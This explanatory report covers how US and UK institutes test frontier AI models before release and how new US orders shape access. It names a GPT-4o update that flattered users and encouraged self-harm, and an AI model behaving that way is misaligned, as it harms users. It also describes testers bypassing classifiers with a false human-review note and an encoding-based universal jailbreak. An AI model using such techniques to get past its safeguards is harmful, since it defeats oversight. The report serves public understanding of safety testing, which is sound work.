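# How governments test frontier AI models before release and decide who may use them

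## Why governments want to see AI models before the public does

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to the public. Since 2023, several governments have hired specialists to run these tests on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In 2026, the United States government also began to influence who may use the strongest of them. Officials are concerned about a few dangerous abilities. A model that writes software and explains school chemistry may also be able to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, and governments want to measure those abilities before the model goes on sale.

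Most of the abilities in question are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software does the same work whether the bank wants to repair the flaw or a thief wants to exploit it. For this reason Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sorts requests about hacking into four classes, ranging from prohibited work such as writing ransomware to benign work such as installing patches. Requests between these extremes are harder to classify. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, write exploits (working attacks that make use of a flaw), and so do criminals. Anthropic distinguishes the two by who is asking and with whose permission, but a model usually cannot determine either from the text of a request.

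Developers therefore add safeguards to the models they release. They train each model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. They also run classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A classifier can block harmless material or miss harmful material, and the developer chooses which error to prefer. Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, which it unveiled in June 2026, so the classifiers block many harmless security questions in order to let fewer harmful ones through.

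A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across most forbidden requests. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks measures how much they add to what an attacker could do with existing tools. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. If this is the right way to measure danger, restricting a model becomes less useful as publicly available tools catch up.

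### Servers and weights

All of this assumes that the developer controls the machines the model runs on. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run a private copy.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), once a developer releases a model's weights, users can switch off any filter outside the model, retrain the model until it stops refusing, and pass on copies, and nobody can monitor what they do with them. In 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the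 same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from a single site.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards into model weights, with little success so far. The best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have done worse in some tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites work in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples broke them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising for biology, though results conflict. Whether this would work for hacking is an open question, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

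A government can restrict access to a closed model but cannot lastingly restrict access to an open one, because developers have no control over people who have downloaded a copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) counters that many companies let customers retrain closed models too, and that researchers stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way. This is a real weakness, but a developer can monitor its retraining service, refuse a customer or close the service down. Even so, restricting a closed model gains little time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and the Singapore document puts the gap at "only several months".

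### A test, step by step

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published in September 2025, describe government testing of the two companies' models. The testers came from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Both companies took part voluntarily.

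Testing begins with the developer giving access, which needs to go well beyond what a customer gets to be useful. Anthropic provided versions of its models ranging from fully protected to completely unprotected, along with descriptions of its safeguards and live scores from its classifiers. OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" models, from which it had removed certain guardrails, and suspended the system that bans misbehaving accounts. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Testers want the unprotected version because they can learn little about a model's ability from a refusal. A model that declines to write an exploit may be unable to write one, or may write one after a single jailbreak.

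The testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how CAISI and AISI, both then under earlier names, tested o1 before its release in December 2024. They asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools in a virtual environment, and had scientific experts probe its work. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, helped with the hacking tests. The version of o1 that the testers received made errors when calling its tools, so they adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover. Without these changes, they would have mistaken its trouble with the tools for a lack of hacking skill.

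The two institutes got different results when they compared o1 with earlier models. On CAISI's 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%. On AISI's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best earlier model solved 46%. The choice of tasks evidently matters a great deal. The institutes called their findings preliminary because time and resources were short. They also noted that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might have scored higher, so the scores are best read as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

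After measuring the ability, the testers turn the safeguards on and attack them. Government testers found that they could get past an early Anthropic classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack, a universal jailbreak, encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. It led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of patching that single flaw.

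Testers report what they find to the developer, often during testing. Between May and August 2025, as OpenAI prepared and launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, its staff met with AISI's about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. By the end, OpenAI wrote, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its safeguards favorably, though it does acknowledge that they could still be broken.

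Finally, the developer decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it as planned. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer does not have to act on the testers' findings.

### Looking, blocking and choosing the users

A government that only examines a model before release learns what it can do and may persuade the developer to change something, but the company still decides when to release it and to whom. Other governments can delay or block a model. The US Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026, when an order against use by foreign nationals led Anthropic to take two models offline. A government may also allow a release but choose who may use the model. In the same month, AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, all of whom the Trump administration had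 approved.

These powers are easy to confuse because one can gradually turn into another. Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models that June, expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's actions together amount to licensing. OpenAI limited its release because officials asked it to, and it agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had acted against its chief rival. Such a request may be legally voluntary and still be hard to refuse. The power to block a release also depends on the power to test, since officials who cannot test a model have to rely on what its developer or the developer's competitors tell them.

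### Bletchley and Seoul

On 2 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading developers to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), called for tests both before and after release and announced the institute that became AISI. The UK government presented the agreement as a move away from letting companies alone judge whether their models are safe. Rappler reported that China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but did not attend the session on testing or join the agreement.

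The agreement did not require any company to hand over a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four developers that had promised access before release had not yet provided it, according to a Computer Weekly article published the following month.

That May, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is stricter than the Bletchley statement in one respect. Each company promised to say in advance what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it. Governments may contribute advice and test results "as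 appropriate".

In 2025 these arrangements led to stronger safeguards but few refusals to release models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that after testing, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, gives the model's skill at hacking as the main reason. The report also states that Anthropic's scaling policy, a safety framework of the kind the Seoul signatories promised to publish, did not require the decision. The company gave the model to selected defenders of important software through a programme called Project Glasswing,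 and began work on safeguards that would let it sell models of similar strength more widely.

In the tests behind the decision, engineers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw, and left it to work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

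A flaw is of little use to an attacker who cannot exploit it, and the change from earlier models was larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. However, the test left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, although Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after Anthropic removed those two. In another comparison, across roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop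 exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to assemble such pieces into a complete attack.

Two other findings may matter more to governments than the scores. First, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning, so an attacker no longer needs to be an expert. Second, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every developer is pursuing. Other companies can therefore expect their models to gain the same ability whether or not they aim for it, and nobody will know that a model has it without testing.

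The evidence had gaps. Outside testers saw the model complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated networks had no active defences, and the model failed on one that imitated industrial control systems. Most of the other findings came from Anthropic, which could not describe more than 99% of the flaws because they were still unpatched in April. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some so that others could check its claims later. Security contractors did review 198 of the model's bug reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

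On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met its country's major lenders that Friday. Banks run on the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos had found flaws, and a successful attack on several banks at once could threaten the whole financial system. Time was also short. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "got everyone really worried", but he acknowledged some truth in the warning.

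It was unclear who had decided to hold Mythos back. Anthropic described the choice as its own and mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with US officials, but Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that the company had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out". The US government had a testing centre and voluntary agreements with developers, but no settled procedure for deciding when a model like Mythos could go on sale.

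## The US Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISI, one of the two institutes that tested o1, is a small office inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024, and its first budget was $10 million, according to a wiki page, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Because Congress passed no law to create the centre, the executive branch can rename it, change its work or replace its director without a vote in Congress, and the Trump administration has done all three.

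### The reporting rule of 2023

For about a year, companies also had to give the government information about frontier models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A company above the threshold had to describe its training activities, say who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and hand over the results of its own safety tests. The order's legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for the national defence.

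The rule only required companies to disclose information. It gave government testers no right to use the models, and companies could release any model once they had filed their reports. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the regulation when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

CAISI's agreements with developers give its staff direct use of a model, which the order never did, but only if the developer chooses to sign. When the order ended, the government lost the minimum it could expect from every large developer, including those without an agreement.

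### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the central term was that NIST would "receive access to major new models" from each company before and after release. The paper also notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Within four months, the centre and its British counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

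In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The centre continued testing (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), although many people had expected testing to suffer. It also began assessing Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the centre to study those models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

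Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements on 5 May 2026. These cover evaluation before and after release and joint research, and they allow testing in classified environments. NIST said the agreements were written to allow a quick response as the technology changes. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. The five signatories include most of the leading American developers but not Meta, which has released many of its models as open weights.

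CAISI is part of NIST, which is not a regulator. NIST's founding statute lets it research measurement and work with willing companies, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 adds that it should support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. CAISI cannot demand a model or fine a developer that withholds one. If its staff found something alarming the day before a launch, they could tell the company and their superiors, but they could not delay the release.

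CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls and used them against Anthropic in June 2026. Developers work with CAISI voluntarily, but the department can take their products off the market, and this may explain some of their cooperation since June 2026. It cannot explain the agreements themselves, because all five companies had signed before the department used export controls in this way.

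### Who does the testing

Much of the expertise needed for national security tests lies outside NIST. In November 2024 the centre set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring it in. The founding members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. People from across the government may join an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

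Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for this arrangement, because much of what a tester needs to know to judge a model's answer is classified. A company's staff may not know a real design principle and could not lawfully write it into a test, so the company cannot check whether its model has revealed it. A national security memorandum of October 2024 therefore gave nuclear and radiological testing to the Energy Department, mainly to its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads.

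Anthropic has described how such work can lead to a safeguard. The nuclear agency's experts spent about a year probing Claude models, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and trained a classifier on them. In preliminary tests, the classifier sorted artificial conversations correctly 96% of the time, but real ones are less clear-cut. Still, the work gave Anthropic a filter it could not have built alone, and the government did not have to reveal its secrets.

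CAISI also has partners outside the security agencies. NIST's website lists a research agreement between the centre and OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, on evaluating AI that federal offices may buy. The centre also tested the new classifier that Anthropic built for Claude Fable 5 after the export-control order.

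### What the published tests measure

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but had published only a handful. The report on the joint test of o1 remains one of the few detailed public accounts of an American model. It covered biology, software development and hacking. In hacking, o1 did better than older models on CAISI's challenges but worse than them on AISI's. The report compared the model with its rivals on each set of tasks but gave no single measure of how far o1 was from the frontier.

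NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the centre ran on servers it rented. The testers used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields and committed to the set before they saw any results. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that a faulty set-up was not lowering the model's scores. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so the model was unlikely to have been trained on their questions. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

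| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
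| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

CAISI combines such scores into one number for each model using item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. This chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, in this case from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

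By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is level with American models about two months old. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests may explain the difference. In the table, V4 Pro is close to the leaders on the well-known public tests of mathematics, science and software repair, but far behind on the two private tests and the hacking challenges. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, or their questions may have leaked into its training data. The private tests may also be harder, and so better at separating strong models, since almost every model now scores above 90% in mathematics.

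The eight-month figure is less certain than it appears. CAISI weights the five fields equally, and a different weighting would change the lag. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges, which matter most to a security agency, and estimated the rest. The centre also works for a government that wants American models to lead. Fixing the benchmarks in advance guards against picking results that favour those models, but the set of benchmarks could still favour them. The report does favour DeepSeek on price, finding its model cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

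A second Chinese model soon made the gap look smaller. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about six months behind American models in general ability, where it matched one from December 2025, and about four months behind in hacking, where it matched one from February 2026. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2 when CAISI finished its work on 8 July, so the assessment could warn people about the model but could not make its release safer.

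The testers were quicker with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the other test, the model had to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

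The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete attack shows only that the model can take over small, badly protected systems once someone has given it access. CAISI and AISI also tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, while ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so for a would-be attacker the practical gap between it and the American models is smaller than the difference in their scores.

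### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but he held the post for only four days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, attributed this to the White House realising that Burns used to work for Anthropic. The company was in open conflict with the administration at the time. The department has not offered another explanation.

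Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official then told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That seems inconsistent with the department's April announcement, which called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

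It had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News published an Associated Press report on the centre, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Raman was still acting head while running the rest of NIST, and other staff had left. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, as in 2024, although it now had to test models from five developers instead of two, as well as Chinese models. AISI, its British counterpart, has about eight times as much money. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had written in April to support funding for NIST and CAISI in the 2027 budget, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

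By then the centre had been renamed again. Its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), used the president's preferred term for AI. Its stated job barely changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

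### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out Executive Order 14409. The order, signed a week earlier, had put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of a new classified test of models' hacking ability and gave NIST only a consulting role on parts of the plan. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the strongest models and how much of the work the public should see.

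Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, raised the first objection from Congress. On 26 June he wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported the security agencies' new role, but argued that published tests help other researchers build better ones and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese software.

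Five Democratic senators followed in August with a letter asking which agencies and officials, including CAISI, now decide whether a model is too risky to release, and under what law (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing. The same month, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why both directors had left and why reports had been blocked. Khanna (2026) also cited press reports that the centre had removed documents about its agreements with developers. The 5 May notice about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI was indeed missing from NIST's list of the centre's news in early December 2026.

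The centre has continued to publish research, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July, after the reported order, and NIST's list has a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Under its newest name, the centre has also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

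The list shows no separate report on an American model since the renaming of June 2025, a year before the halt, although CAISI was testing American models throughout. The order of June 2026 seems to have reinforced an existing practice of not publishing them. Khanna wrote that the latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer cover propaganda, even though the administration's own plan had asked for that work. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 had warned of censorship as well as security flaws.

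There are good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and developers would share less if every weakness became public. These reasons justify leaving out details, but they are weaker grounds for withholding even the headline scores of American models, since CAISI published GPT-5.5's hacking score in its report on DeepSeek.

### Closer to the White House

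In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites the news site The Information as its source for the plan. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently begun receiving requests to report informally to a White House office. Kratsios and Cairncross therefore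 appear to hold much of the practical authority over the centre, although Raman formally runs it.

Critics fear that political appointees could now soften or bury findings that embarrass a favoured company, or play up those that hurt an unfavoured one. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan experts. Nobody has pointed to a finding that was altered. The critics' best evidence is the treatment of Burns. If the Post's account is right, the White House judged the head of a technical office on the basis of a former employer. The results on American models stay private, so an outsider would be unlikely to notice if a result had been changed.

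Others think the move could help. An office with $10 million and no permanent head has little influence inside a standards institute. Officials who work close to the president may get a hearing, and perhaps a larger budget, that NIST could not get for them. In June 2026 the government was making decisions about particular models within days, and testers who are absent from those discussions cannot correct a misreading of their results. But more influence would not by itself protect the results from interference. Publishing them would help, as would a director whom the White House could not easily dismiss, and the October plan included neither.

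## The US order for a voluntary 30-day review

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of such models. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first outside organisations to use them.

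### The May draft

Trump planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump said that day that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI (quoted in the newsletter binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

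The most significant change between the draft and the signed order was the length of the review, which was voluntary in both. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* that the draft asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, and that industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases. Leading developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so a model held for 90 days might have a successor before it launched.

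An editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both this and EDUCAUSE's account can be right, since changing 90 days to 30 alters very little of the wording. Or Politico may have obtained a later draft than the one EDUCAUSE describes.

### What Section 3 provides

The order gave three parts of the government 60 days to build the review: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks. They had to consult several others, including NIST.

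Their first task was to set up a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means secret hacking tests with a secret pass mark. A model that reaches the mark can become a "covered frontier model". Under President Biden's reporting rule, a company could tell from the computing it planned to use whether it was covered, but under the new order it has to ask the government.

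The NSA director makes the decision and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and others. The order's wording is unclear about what the director decides. It requires the agencies to determine the threshold for designating a model, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Under a strict reading, the director sets the threshold. The usual reading, shared by the think tank IAPS, is that the director decides which models are covered.

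The other task was to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help officials select "trusted partners" for early access. Early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Much of the reporting wrongly describes this as 30 days before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Public release follows a period of partner access for which the order sets no length, so the public may get the model more than 30 days after the government does.

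Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as a source of such a power, but Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 45 days.

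### One model from submission to launch

Suppose a company has a new closed model that is unusually good at hacking. It plans to give the model to selected partners on 1 October and launch it publicly some weeks later.

In August the company asks the government whether the model is covered. The order lets companies ask while a model is still in development, but officials told them they would prefer something close to the public version, according to Axios, which cited sources briefed at White House meetings. Tests of an early version can be misleading, as nearly happened in 2024 when o1 had trouble with its tools.

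Government specialists run the model on the classified tests. The company does not see the tasks, but officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". If the model falls below the threshold, the company has nothing more to do under the order. If the NSA director designates the model, the company gives the government access from 1 September, 30 days before the partners' date. The order does not specify whether time spent on the classified tests counts towards the 30 days.

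During September, officials from several agencies examine the model, with no single office in charge. Axios reported that the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Meanwhile, the company and the government agree on a list of partners, perhaps a large bank, a grid operator and the maker of an operating system.

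The partners receive the model on 1 October and use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The company then chooses its launch date. It does not need approval, and the order does not require the government to reach a verdict by the end of its 30 days.

If officials find something alarming on 29 September, they can ask the company to wait, but the order allows the company to refuse. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 exposed gaps in the process, since nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. It proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

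### The clearinghouse and NSPM-11

Section 2 of the order addresses the problem that models like Mythos find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If several companies scan the same program, its maintainers may get the same report many times while nobody checks other programs. The order therefore directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which patches should come first.

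The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it had already begun taking in reports, but did not name any participating company. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for documents about the review, describes a weakness of the clearinghouse in its *Complaint* (2026), which is that it appears to depend on a 2015 law shielding companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That shield lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, most recently to 30 September 2026. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the shield to 11 December, while the House passed a funding bill without an extension.

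Funding for the clearinghouse is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in its 2027 budget. It also says that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of serious, unpatched flaws would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11). Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, dates it a day later and reads the two together as a more cautious turn in an administration that had begun by removing its predecessor's AI rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the memorandum also directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", provided that the systems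 are reliable and controllable. It tells the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres.

The NSA therefore both judges whether a new model is dangerous and belongs to a group of agencies ordered to use such models. The Congressional Research Service describes the review window as time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it would benefit from a month of exclusive access to a powerful hacking tool, whatever it concluded about the risk to the public. This interest may make the NSA a more capable tester, but it also gives the agency a reason to want models early and to keep its findings to itself.

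### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but did not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

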